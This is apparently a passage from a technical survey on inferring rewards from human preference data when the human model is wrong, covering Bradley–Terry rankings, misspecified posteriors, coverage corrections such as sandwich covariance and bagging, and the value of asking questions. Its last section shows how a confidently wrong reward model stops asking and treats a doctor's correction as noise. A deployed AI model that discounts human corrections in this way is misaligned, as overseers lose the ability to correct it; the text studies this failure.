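Leaderboards for language models have the same problem, because people vote on some pairs of models far more often than on others. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines several ranking scores directly from the real choice probabilities. One of them, the Bradley–Terry projection, uses ordinary least squares to find the scores whose differences are closest to the log odds of each pair. Each pair counts equally, however often people have compared it. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the projection returns the model's scores.

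When every pair is included, an option's projected score is the sum of its log odds against the others, divided by the number of options. In the three-option example, A gets (0.20 + 0.41)/3 = 0.20, B gets (−0.20 + 2.94)/3 = 0.91 and C gets −1.12. Shifting all three scores so that C is zero gives A 1.32 and B 2.03. These scores are the same for every question mix that includes all three pairs, but B still comes first, an error caused by unequal noise.

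Frauen and colleagues consider two alternatives to the projection. The Borda score, which is an option's average chance of beating another option, also puts B first, with 70% to A's 57.5%. Rank centrality scores each option by the share of time a hypothetical evaluator spends on it while switching between options, with better options more likely to come next. Their formula puts A first with 42%, ahead of B with 36%, but it requires the evaluator to move at every step. If the evaluator could stay with the current option whenever it beat a randomly chosen rival, B would lead with 48% to A's 40%. A's first place therefore depends more on the requirement to move than on any correction for A being hard to judge.

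Frauen and colleagues estimate the projection from votes by starting with a machine-learning model of the choice probabilities and correcting it with the observed votes. The correction weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of observing the pair being compared, so votes on rarely compared pairs count more. The method can become unstable if some pairs almost never appear.

One simulation used preferences that departed from the Bradley–Terry model to varying degrees. An estimator that assumed the model was correct did best when preferences followed it, but the projection estimator did better under misspecification. Error was measured relative to the projection, so the simulation shows that the projection estimator finds its own target under misspecification, but doesn't test whether that target is close to what people want.

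They also ranked 20 language models using votes on 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. The Borda, rank centrality and Bradley–Terry rankings broadly agreed with an earlier published ranking, though Bradley–Terry differed the most. No true ranking exists for these data, so the comparison can't show which score is best.

Recent statistical work has relaxed other parts of the Bradley–Terry model. Frauen and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Li and Li and by Spokoiny, that derive confidence statements for context-adjusted versions of the model. They say both papers still use Bradley–Terry-type scores.

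### When the wrong curve still gives the right direction

An error in the noise form can also be harmless if the questions meet a certain condition. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with true weights w, and the person chooses the first of two options with probability G(w · d), where d is the difference in features between the options and G is an increasing function. The system wrongly assumes that G is logistic.

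Paul Ruud proved in 1983 that discrete choice models fitted by maximum likelihood can recover the direction of the true weights even when the noise model is wrong. Each fitted weight then equals the true weight times the same positive constant. Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan generalized the result to other convex losses in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989). The result requires a condition on the feature differences d. When d averages zero over all comparisons, its average among comparisons with the same value of w · d, where w is the vector of true weights, must be proportional to that value. Normal distributions of d satisfy this condition, as do all others whose contours are ellipses.

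The proof for comparisons starts with any candidate weights v. Among questions with the same value of w · d, the person's choice probability is constant, while v · d may vary. The log-loss is convex in v · d, so replacing v · d with its average over those questions cannot raise the expected loss. Under the condition, this average is a constant times w · d. Some multiple of w therefore has an expected loss no higher than that of v, so the closest weights are a multiple of w. The multiple is positive because G is increasing.

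The condition on feature differences matters in practice. Suppose a person picks the better option 80% of the time, however large the difference in reward. With normally distributed feature differences, a logistic fit would find the right direction even though the person's choice curve is a step. But if the system uses only three options, worth 5, 1 and 0, and asks about each pair equally often, the fitted rewards are 1.94, 0.97 and 0. The order is right, but the fitted reward of the best option is twice that of the middle one, when it should be five times as large.

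Even with suitable questions, the result requires the noise to depend on the question only through w · d. The medical answers violate this requirement. A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1, but the better option is chosen 55% of the time in one comparison and 95% in the other.

### The case that small errors do little harm

The human models in these examples are substantially wrong. If small errors did proportionally small harm, improving the human model would steadily improve the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues proved one result against this and one in favour.

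The unfavourable result covers any problem with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any finite dataset. There is always some way the person could really behave that differs from the model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence, in every situation and for every reward, but makes the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards in the hypothesis space. Each action in the dataset is the one the person was most likely to take, so the dataset isn't unlucky in the usual sense.

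Given a dataset, Hong and colleagues pick a true reward far from the inferred one and change the person's behaviour under that reward only, raising the probability density in a tiny interval around each observed action. Narrowing the intervals enough makes the divergence as small as desired. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The system sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, and the person has an unusual tendency to choose numbers extremely close to 1 that appears only when θ is below 0.001.

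Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because someone has to tailor the bias to the data. The theorem also concerns only a fixed dataset. The posterior eventually settles according to many new choices by the person, and those would rarely fall in the tiny intervals.

Their favourable result bounds the error under an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires the log-loss to curve upwards in the reward parameters everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive constant c. The reason this helps is easiest to see with unlimited data. Let D be the distance between the closest reward θ† and the true reward θ*. Since θ† minimizes a function with curvature of at least c,

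K(θ*) − K(θ†) ≥ (c/2) × D²

K(θ†) cannot be negative, so

D² ≤ 2K(θ*)/c

The squared error is at most a constant times the divergence of the human model at the true reward. Hong and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the expected error over finite datasets.

In the vending machine example, the bound is informative when the assumed noise level is close to the real one. Suppose the system considers rewards that put tea above coffee by between 0 and 1.7, and the woman's real noise level is 0.5. If the system assumes β = 0.55, the bound is 0.156 and the actual error is 0.154. If it assumes β = 2, the bound is about 2.65, which is larger than the whole range of rewards it considers, and the actual error is 1.27. In the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature shrinks as predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, which loosens the bound.

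Strong log-concavity can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues describe it intuitively as requiring that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it does not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. In their counterexample on a 3 by 3 grid, moving up from the centre is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They state the assumption for each situation and action separately. A Bradley–Terry model with several weights cannot satisfy that version, because a single comparison carries no information about features that both options share. With unlimited data, it is enough for the average loss to be curved in every direction, which requires sufficiently varied questions.

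Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two biases, false beliefs about how the environment responds to actions and excessive discounting of future rewards. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grid experiments, the bound for false beliefs is 100,000 times the error in the transition probabilities, so an error of 0.01 would allow a divergence of 1,000 nats per decision.

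The experimental results were more encouraging than these constants. The first set of experiments used three 8 by 4 grids in which a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. The system inferred the goal's value by modelling the person as Boltzmann-rational. The person actually either underestimated a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction or discounted the future too heavily. The error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence of the human model, and small divergences led to small errors.

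The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The pattern was the same, both for simulated players who misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways and for those who had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate the players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off centre. The researchers treated this policy as the real human and inferred the pad's position under a series of assumed models, which ranged from near-optimal play to the policy itself. The inferred position became more accurate as the assumed model approached the policy.

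These tests support the favourable result in fairly easy conditions. In every case the system inferred a single number, so it could not confuse one part of the reward with another. The human data came from a pooled imitation of 10 players, and each series of assumed models moved directly towards that imitation. A researcher who improves a model of human behaviour without knowing the right answer may fix one error but leave another that it used to cancel.

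### The case that small errors can do great harm

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded nearly the opposite, that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They object to Hong and colleagues' use of Euclidean distance between reward parameters. Two rewards can be far apart by this measure yet rank every policy identically, or be very close yet rank policies in opposite orders.

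They use the STARC distance instead. To compute it, they remove from each reward everything that doesn't affect how it ranks policies, such as a constant added to every outcome, then scale what remains to length 1 and take half the Euclidean distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward does little harm by the standard of the other.

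The two measures can disagree in both directions, as three of the examples show.

| Example | True reward | Inferred reward | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine with the wrong β | Tea better by 1.7 | Tea better by 0.42 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Almost indifferent person | X better by 0.01 | Y better by 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Medical answers, equal mix | 2, 1, 0 | 1.06, 1.43, 0 | 1.03 | 0.38 |

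The almost indifferent person illustrates Skalse and Abate's first negative theorem. At β = 1, she picks X 50.25% of the time, and someone with the inferred reward would pick it 49.75% of the time. A tiny change in behaviour therefore separates two opposite rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem affects every human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. Even if the observed behaviour is very close to what the model predicts, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1.

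Excluding rewards that are small overall does not avoid the problem. The theorem still applies if the hypothesis space contains all rewards of some fixed size, because nearly all of a reward's size can come from parts that don't affect behaviour. It would not apply if the part that does affect behaviour had both a minimum and a maximum size. A standard compactness argument then shows that sufficiently similar behaviour under the Boltzmann model always implies similar rewards. The theorem is therefore most worrying for people who are nearly indifferent, and acting on the wrong reward usually does them little harm.

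Skalse and Abate's other negative theorems concern errors about the environment and the discount factor, and these are harder to dismiss. In their 2023 paper, they expected a slightly wrong discount factor to give a roughly correct ranking of policies. Their 2024 paper proves that this is not guaranteed, because the STARC distance can reach at least 0.5 for any error in the discount factor, however small. The same is true of any error in the assumed effects of actions.

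Suppose a person can go directly to a destination, for a reward of 1, or take a two-step detour, for a reward of 0. She discounts each step by a factor of 0.91, but the system assumes 0.90. From her choices, it correctly infers that the direct route is better by 1. Many reward functions are consistent with that difference, including one that gives −180 at the first step of the detour and 200 at the second. These amounts cancel at a discount factor of 0.90, but at her real discount factor of 0.91 the detour would be worth −180 + 182 = 2, which is more than the direct route. A system that settled on this reward function would send her on the detour once it used the right discount factor.

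Errors about the effects of actions work in a similar way. Suppose that stepping right on a slippery floor moves an agent straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward gives 3 for landing straight right and nothing for the diagonals. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a floor with good grip, the first gives 3 for each step to the right and the second gives −1.

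These counterexamples explain most of the disagreement with Hong and colleagues, whose bounds cover the same two biases. They assume that the data identify a unique reward and that the log-loss is curved in every direction. In the detour example, adding 200 to the second step and subtracting 180 from the first doesn't change the system's predictions, so the loss is flat in that direction and their bound doesn't apply. Their grid experiments excluded such cancellations because the only unknown was the value of the goal. Skalse and Abate consider the first assumption unrealistic in most real problems and describe the second, strong log-concavity, as opaque and mostly unexamined.

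Skalse and Abate analyse the worst case, so a single pair of rewards, however unlikely, is enough for them to classify a human model as not robust. The detour example needs rewards of about 200 to reverse a preference of 1, and the required rewards grow as the error in the discount factor shrinks. A prior that favours small or simple rewards would give such rewards little probability. They acknowledge that restricting the hypothesis space could remove some of their counterexamples. In their 2023 paper, they note that a wrong discount factor causes no error about the optimal policy if only one transition carries a reward. But such a restriction is safe only if the true reward satisfies it.

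The two approaches give more similar results for noise than for discounting or the environment. A slightly wrong β is harmless by the STARC distance and causes a small error by the Euclidean one, provided that the rewards are bounded. Skalse and Abate's guarantee for a wrong β doesn't cover noise that varies between questions. Such noise also tends to fall outside their framework, which requires some reward to reproduce the person's behaviour exactly. No reward does so for the medical answers, and the closest one depends on the mix of questions. A bound like the one Hong and colleagues prove still applies with unlimited data, because the three questions together make the average loss curve in every direction. But it limits only the distance between the rewards, and the distance of 1.03 in this example is large enough for A and B to swap ranks.

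## How narrow the posterior becomes, and what its credible sets cover

A 95% credible set holds 95% of the posterior probability, and a system that relies on one usually treats it as a range that contains the true reward 95% of the time. The set's coverage is the share of repeated datasets in which it does contain the true reward. With a correct human model and plenty of data, the two percentages agree. With a wrong model, they can differ because the set has the wrong width, the wrong centre, or both.

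### Credible sets under a correct model

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the posterior when data are plentiful. It assumes that the human model is correct, that its predictions change smoothly with the reward, and that the prior density is continuous and positive around the true reward. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. Its covariance is the inverse Fisher information divided by n. The Fisher information measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood peaks at the true reward.

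Across datasets, the estimate varies around the true reward with the same covariance as the posterior. Bochkina attributes the efficiency of Bayesian inference in large samples to this match. The match also gives credible sets the right coverage.

The woman at the vending machine gets tea on 70% of her visits. If the system correctly assumes β = 0.5 and she gets tea on exactly 70 of 100 visits, the estimated difference in reward between tea and coffee is 1.7, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.44 and a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 2.55. A different set of 100 visits might include 65 or 76 teas, which would give an estimate of 1.2 or 2.3. The standard deviation of the estimate across such sets is also 0.44, so about 95% of the intervals contain the true difference.

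### The theorem for a wrong model

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution when the model is wrong. The posterior's width and the estimate's actual variation then depend on two different matrices.

V is the curvature of the expected log-loss at the closest reward θ†. It measures how quickly the average loss rises as the reward moves away from θ†. D is the variance of the gradient of the log-loss at θ†, which measures how unevenly single observations pull on the estimate. Writing θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood estimate, the results for large n are

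posterior ≈ normal with centre θ̂ and covariance V⁻¹/n

θ̂ ≈ normal with centre θ† and covariance V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n

Statisticians call the second covariance the sandwich covariance because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹. Bochkina's review cites a result that no unbiased estimate of θ† can have a smaller variance than this if the real distribution is unknown. A posterior narrower than the sandwich covariance therefore implies more precision than the data can provide.

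Suppose the model predicts that the first option in a comparison wins with probability q, but it actually wins with probability p. With respect to the log odds, the curvature of the expected loss is q(1 − q), and the mean square of the loss gradient is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². V and D average these quantities over the questions, weighted by each question's features. The curvature depends only on the predicted probability, so the posterior's width reflects the noise that the model assumes. The mean squared gradient exceeds the curvature by (p − q)(1 − 2q). This difference is positive when the predicted favourite wins less often than predicted, which tends to make the posterior too narrow, and negative when the favourite wins more often.

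If the model is correct, p = q on every question, so V = D and the sandwich covariance reduces to V⁻¹/n. This is the covariance given by the ordinary theorem, where V is the Fisher information.

The proof compares θ† with nearby rewards. Write a nearby reward as θ† + h/√n, and let G be the sum of the log-likelihood gradients at θ†, divided by √n. A quadratic expansion of the log-likelihood gives

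ln[P(data | θ† + h/√n)/P(data | θ†)] ≈ h · G − ½ hᵀVh

Completing the square turns the right side into −½(h − V⁻¹G)ᵀV(h − V⁻¹G), plus a term that does not involve h. The prior is almost constant over such a small region, so it drops out, leaving a normal distribution for h with mean V⁻¹G and covariance V⁻¹. The average gradient at θ† is zero because θ† minimizes the expected loss, so by the central limit theorem G is approximately normal with mean zero and covariance D. The centre V⁻¹G therefore has covariance V⁻¹DV⁻¹, so the real variability of the choices affects where the posterior is centred but not how wide it is.

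This argument covers only rewards within a few multiples of 1/√n of θ†. Kleijn and van der Vaart must also show that the posterior probability outside this region vanishes, and most of their conditions serve that purpose. The closest reward must be unique and lie away from the edge of the hypothesis space. A small change in the reward must change the log-likelihood of an observation by only a limited amount, and the expected loss must curve upwards in every direction at θ†. As in their 2006 theorem on concentration, the prior must cover the area around θ† (here with a continuous density), and statistical tests must be able to rule out distant rewards. Such tests exist if the hypothesis space is closed and bounded, the closest reward is unique and the model is suitably continuous.

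For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the log-loss is convex, so rewards far from θ† again need no separate condition. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (Miller, 2019) shows that it is then enough for the average loss to converge to a limit with zero gradient and positive curvature at θ†, and for its third derivatives to stay bounded near that point. The result applies to any sequence of loss functions with these properties, even if they come from a misspecified model or from no probability model at all.

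The posterior can narrow faster when θ† lies on the edge of the permitted range. This happened in the earlier system that assumed β = 5 for a nearly random chooser and excluded reward differences below 0.5. Its closest permitted reward was on the edge, where the expected loss still has a slope, so the posterior has an exponential shape and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 would typically shrink the range that holds 95% of the probability from 0.015 to 0.00015.

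### A correct width around the wrong value

If the system at the vending machine assumes β = 2 instead of 0.5, the 70 teas in 100 visits produce a credible interval for the reward difference from 0.21 to 0.64. The model can still match the real 70% exactly, so V equals D and the interval has the right width. About 95% of such intervals contain 0.42, the difference in the closest reward. But the true difference is 1.7, and the interval would reach it only if she got tea on at least 94 of the 100 visits, which has a probability of less than one in ten million.

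With more data, the credible interval shrinks towards θ† in proportion to 1/√n, but the distance from θ† to the true reward stays fixed. Coverage therefore tends to zero for any quantity on which the two rewards differ. Correcting the interval's width doesn't change this limit as long as the corrected interval also shrinks to θ†.

Coverage falls as the error grows relative to the interval's width. Suppose the closest reward is wrong by 0.1, and the estimate and the posterior both have a standard deviation of 3/√n. The 95% interval then contains the true value in 94% of datasets after 100 comparisons, 83% after 900, 48% after 3,600 and 2% after 14,400. A slightly wrong model can therefore produce good intervals in a small study and bad ones in a larger version of the same study.

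### The width in the three-option example

In the three-option example, unequal noise makes the closest reward 0.37 higher for B than for A, although A is better. Suppose the system draws each comparison at random from the three pairs. The following values determine V and D.

| Pair | Real share | Predicted share | Curvature, q(1 − q) | Mean squared gradient, p(1 − p) + (p − q)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
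| A beats B | 55% | 41% | 0.241 | 0.268 |
| A beats C | 60% | 74% | 0.191 | 0.260 |
| B beats C | 95% | 81% | 0.155 | 0.068 |

With C fixed at zero, each diagonal entry of V is a third of the total curvature of the pairs that include that option. The entry is (0.241 + 0.191)/3, or 0.144, for A and (0.241 + 0.155)/3, or 0.132, for B. The off-diagonal entry is −0.241/3, or −0.080. Inverting this matrix gives variances of 10.50 for A and 11.44 for B, with a covariance of 6.39, each divided by n. The posterior variance of B's lead over A is therefore (10.50 + 11.44 − 2 × 6.39)/n, or about 9.17/n, which gives a standard deviation of 3.03/√n. The same steps with D in the middle give a real standard deviation of 3.09/√n.

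| Difference | Value in the closest reward | Posterior standard deviation × √n | Real standard deviation × √n | How often a 95% interval contains the closest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.37 | 3.03 | 3.09 | 94.5% |
| A over C | 1.06 | 3.24 | 3.46 | 93.3% |
| B over C | 1.43 | 3.38 | 2.96 | 97.5% |

The same posterior is thus too narrow for two of the differences and too wide for the third, between B and C. B beats C more often than the model predicts, so the data on that pair vary less than the model implies. If the system asked each question exactly n/3 times instead of drawing pairs at random, the real standard deviation of B's lead over A would fall to 2.95/√n, and the posterior would be slightly too wide for that difference as well.

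These discrepancies are small compared with the error in the posterior's centre. After 1,000 comparisons, a typical 95% interval for B's lead over A runs from 0.19 to 0.56, and the posterior gives the true order a probability of about 1 in 20,000. The sandwich covariance widens the interval by 2%, to 0.18 to 0.57, but the wrong ranking remains practically certain.

With less data, the interval more often allows for the correct order. After 100 comparisons, it typically runs from −0.22 to 0.97, and it reaches zero or below in about 76% of datasets. This share falls to 43% after 300 comparisons and to 3% after 1,000. Every positive rescaling of the true reward gives B a lower reward than A, so an interval entirely above zero excludes all of them.

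### Correlated answers

Correlated answers can cause the opposite problem, where the posterior has the correct centre but a badly wrong width. Suppose a man likes jazz and classical music equally. Each evening, he favours whichever he happened to hear earlier that day, picking it 80% of the time. A music service asks him to choose between the two 25 times an evening for 40 evenings and treats the 1,000 answers as independent under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

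Over many evenings he picks jazz half the time, so the closest reward difference is zero, which is also the true one. If his answers were independent, the number of jazz choices in an evening would have a variance of 25 × 0.25, or 6.25. The real variance is 60.25, the sum of 25 × 0.16 from the randomness within an evening and (25 × 0.3)² from the change in his leaning between evenings. D, calculated from the gradient of the whole dataset, is therefore 9.6 times V.

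The posterior has a standard deviation of 0.063, but the estimate's actual standard deviation across datasets is 0.196. The 95% interval contains zero in only 47% of datasets. In the rest, the system assigns at least 97.5% probability to a preference that the man doesn't have. Coverage would stay at 47% no matter how many evenings the service added, although the false preferences it inferred would become smaller.

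Kleijn and van der Vaart's original theorem is mainly about independent observations. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2023) gives a version that also covers dependent ones. This version requires the total gradient at θ† to grow no faster than √n, the curvature to converge to a positive limit, and the loss to stay clearly higher away from θ† than at θ†. The answers about music satisfy these conditions because the evenings are independent.

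Koers and colleagues developed the theorem for hierarchical models, in which a hidden random function generates the observations through another, often complicated, process. Cosmologists use such models to infer properties of the universe from present-day measurements. The exact likelihood often takes too much computation, so researchers replace it with a normal distribution that has the correct mean and covariance. Koers and colleagues prove that the closest parameter is then the true one, provided that the means and covariances identify it and certain other conditions hold. The credible sets can still be too narrow or too wide.

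Splitting a ranking into pairs creates a similar problem. If a person ranks four chatbot responses, a developer can extract six pairwise comparisons and multiply their likelihoods as if the comparisons were independent. The product is a composite likelihood. Miller shows that, under fairly general conditions, a posterior based on this kind of likelihood still concentrates on the true parameter when the underlying model is correct, but its coverage is usually wrong without an adjustment. When K equally good responses are ranked in random order, D is (K + 1)/3 times V. A 95% interval for the difference between two responses then covers the true difference 87% of the time with four responses per ranking, and 72% with nine.

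### Replacing the width with the sandwich covariance

The most direct correction keeps the centre of the posterior and replaces its covariance. In *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (2013), Ulrich Müller proposes an artificial normal posterior centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate with the sandwich covariance. He proves that, in large samples, decisions about θ† based on this distribution generally have a lower expected loss than decisions based on the original posterior. The gain comes from decisions that depend on the amount of uncertainty, because a system that uses only the posterior mean acts the same way under either distribution.

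An analyst can estimate V from the curvature of the observed loss and D from the observed gradients. For the answers about music, the analyst must first sum the gradients within each evening, because treating the 1,000 gradients as independent would give a D almost equal to V and leave the interval too narrow.

Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, build the correction into the posterior itself. Let g(θ) be the total gradient of the log-likelihood at θ, divided by √n, and let W(θ) be an estimate of its covariance. Their Q-posterior is proportional to

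prior × det(W(θ))^(−1/2) × exp(−½ g(θ)ᵀ W(θ)⁻¹ g(θ))

The exponent penalizes a parameter value if the gradient there is too far from zero for sampling variation to explain. Near the maximum-likelihood estimate, g(θ) is approximately −√n V(θ − θ̂) and W is close to D. The exponent is therefore close to −(n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀVD⁻¹V(θ − θ̂), and a normal distribution with this exponent has covariance V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n. This is the sandwich covariance, which the method obtains without calculating second derivatives. When the model is correct, the method's posterior agrees with the ordinary posterior in large samples.

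Unlike Müller's artificial posterior, the Q-posterior need not be normal. Frazier and colleagues consider this an advantage when parameters have limits, such as weights that cannot be negative. The Q-posterior also needs no tuning constant, unlike tempered posteriors, whose width depends on the learning rate η. But they define a well-calibrated credible set as one that contains, with the stated probability, the parameter whose model is closest in KL divergence to the distribution that generated the data. Their guarantee does not extend to the true parameter if it differs from that one.

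### Averaging posteriors over resampled data

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, estimates sampling variation by reusing the data. Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, apply it to Bayesian inference. They draw M observations with replacement from the original n, compute an ordinary posterior from them, and repeat this many times. The bagged posterior is the average of these posteriors.

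Its covariance is the average covariance of the separate posteriors plus the covariance of their means. The first part reflects the uncertainty that the model recognizes, and the second reflects how much the answer changes with the data. If M is c times n, the total for large n is

(V⁻¹ + V⁻¹DV⁻¹)/(cn)

When the resampled datasets are as large as the original (c = 1), the bagged posterior's covariance is larger than the sandwich covariance. *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019) proves that bagged credible intervals for the closest parameter are then conservative in large samples. If the model is correct, these intervals are wider than necessary, because the variance is twice what it should be. Setting c = 2 removes this excess for a correct model, but the intervals are no longer guaranteed to be conservative for a wrong one.

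Huggins and Miller illustrate the benefit of bagging with six datasets of 100 observations each. The observations have a standard deviation of 5, but the model assumes 1. Five of the six ordinary 95% intervals miss the true mean, while all six bagged intervals contain it. The formulas predict coverage of about 30% for the ordinary intervals and 95% for the bagged ones.

Many of the ordinary posteriors in this experiment barely overlap, and Huggins and Miller base a criterion on this. If two independent studies each produce a valid 95% confidence set for the same quantity, both sets contain it with probability at least 0.95², or 90.25%, so the sets must overlap at least that often. In their example, the ordinary intervals overlap only about 42% of the time.

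Huggins and Miller present the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, since a method that always returned the same set would satisfy it. In the three-option example, two independent studies of the same person would produce overlapping 95% intervals for B's lead over A in about 99% of cases, yet with enough data both would confidently rank the options in the wrong order. Replication can reveal intervals of the wrong width, but it would not reveal this error because the centres of both intervals share it.

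The coverage from bagging also depends on which units are resampled. For the answers about music, resampling whole evenings raises coverage from 47% to about 96%. Resampling single answers breaks the correlation within each evening, and coverage reaches only 63%.

A bagged posterior requires a separate posterior for every resampled dataset, which takes a lot of computation for large models. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation with variational approximations, which replace each posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The paper uses the mean-field family, which treats the parameters as independent. On its own, this approximation generally underestimates the variance of single parameters and ignores their correlations. Fan and colleagues prove that bagging adds the full sandwich term V⁻¹DV⁻¹, including the correlations,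 if the approximation is not also applied to hidden variables. The separate V⁻¹ term in the covariance formula for bagging becomes the inverse of only the diagonal part of V.

The intervals below show how each correction would change B's lead over A after 1,000 comparisons, assuming the estimate equals the closest value.

| Method | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 0.096 | 0.19 to 0.56 |
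| Sandwich covariance or Q-posterior | 0.098 | 0.18 to 0.57 |
| Bagged posterior, c = 1 | 0.137 | 0.11 to 0.64 |
| Mean-field variational bagging, c = 1 | 0.155 | 0.07 to 0.68 |

All four intervals exclude the true order. The bagged intervals come closer to including it because they are wider than needed to account for sampling variation, but this extra width would soon disappear with more comparisons.

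### Intervals for the true value

Methods that correct the posterior's width take θ† as their target. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian researcher who doubts the model should care about that target. They remove sampling error by assuming the researcher knows the real distribution of the data exactly. The researcher also has a prior over how the model might be wrong, and wants to learn a true parameter whose meaning doesn't depend on the model. Their pseudo-true value minimizes a weighted squared distance between the model and the data, so it may differ from the value that minimizes KL divergence.

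Within the class of priors studied, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only if the prior treats the model's errors as negligible. The researcher must also keep believing that the errors are as small as possible after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. Seemingly small changes to such a prior prevent this concentration. A researcher who took the model's errors seriously could therefore remain uncertain about the true parameter even with unlimited data. An ordinary reward posterior excludes this uncertainty because it treats the human model as certain.

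One way to allow for model error is to set a limit on the misfit and keep every parameter value that stays within it. Andrews and colleagues point out that, in their setting, the resulting range narrows as the observed misfit grows, because fewer values stay within the limit. They propose an interval that widens instead. It is centred at the pseudo-true value, and its width is proportional to the square root of the smallest misfit any parameter value can achieve. It has the correct average coverage of the true parameter under every prior in their class, with no upper limit on how wrong the model can be. The main assumption is that, after suitable weighting, the errors in the model's equations are equally likely to point in any direction.

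The three-option example shows how wide such an interval can be. The Bradley–Terry projection, the least-squares fit to the three pairs' log odds, puts B ahead of A by 0.71 and misses each log odds by 0.91. Under the assumption about directions, a 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −16 to 17. Even a 50% interval runs from −0.6 to 2.0, so it doesn't settle which of the two has the higher reward. The intervals are wide because three pairs determine two reward differences, which leaves only one independent measure of misfit, so the 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors to either side. With ten options, the 45 pairs would determine nine differences, and the multiplier would fall to about 2.

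The assumption about directions is questionable for human noise because the errors follow a pattern. A person who finds one option hard to judge is noisier in every comparison that involves it. The method also works only if the model's errors show up as misfit. The household robot that assumed the same β for comparisons and demonstrations got a man's priorities backwards but matched his choices exactly, so there was no misfit from which to calculate a wider interval.

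## What a confident posterior does to questions, deference and data collection

A system that maximizes expected reward asks a question or accepts a correction only if it expects a gain from doing so under its own posterior. When it is wrong and nearly certain, it expects almost no gain from checking, so it keeps acting on an error that it might have found if it had been less certain.

### The value of a question

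Decision theorists measure the most that a question could be worth by the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = E[max r(a)] − max E[r(a)]

Both maxima run over the available actions a, and both expectations use the system's posterior. The first term is the expected reward if the system learns the true reward before choosing, and the second is the expected reward if it chooses now. The difference is never negative, and no real question can be worth more, because no answer can give the system more information about the reward than learning the true reward would.

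In the three-option example, the closest reward puts the short answer B ahead of the detailed answer A, although A is better. Option C is too far behind to matter. If the posterior for B's lead is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula becomes

EVPI = s φ(m/s) − m Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. Here m is 0.374 and s is 3.03/√n. After 300 comparisons, s is 0.175, so the EVPI is 0.175 × 0.0406 − 0.374 × 0.0163, or about 0.001.

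| Comparisons | Posterior probability that A is better | EVPI in fitted reward units | Highest error rate at which "A is better" changes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 0.016 | 1 in 26 |
| 300 | 1.6% | 0.001 | 1 in 370 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.000001 | 1 in 360,000 |

The real loss from choosing B doesn't shrink. Each time the system shows B instead of A, the person loses 1 in their own units, or about 0.49 in fitted units if the true reward is rescaled to fit the data as well as possible. After 1,000 comparisons, the system therefore underestimates the value of the answer by a factor of nearly half a million.

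Suppose asking a doctor which answer is better carries a penalty of 0.005 fitted units. After 100 comparisons, the system typically asks, learns that A is better and shows A from then on. After 300, it doesn't ask and keeps showing B, so the extra 200 comparisons made it perform worse.

The last column of the table allows for a doctor who can be wrong. If the system assumes that the doctor errs with probability ε, B's expected lead after the doctor says "A is better" is proportional to ε(m + EVPI) − (1 − ε)EVPI. The system switches to A only if this is negative. If it expects the doctor to be wrong once in 100 answers, the doctor can correct it after 100 comparisons but not after 300, because by then it treats the correction as one of the doctor's mistakes.

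### The off-switch game

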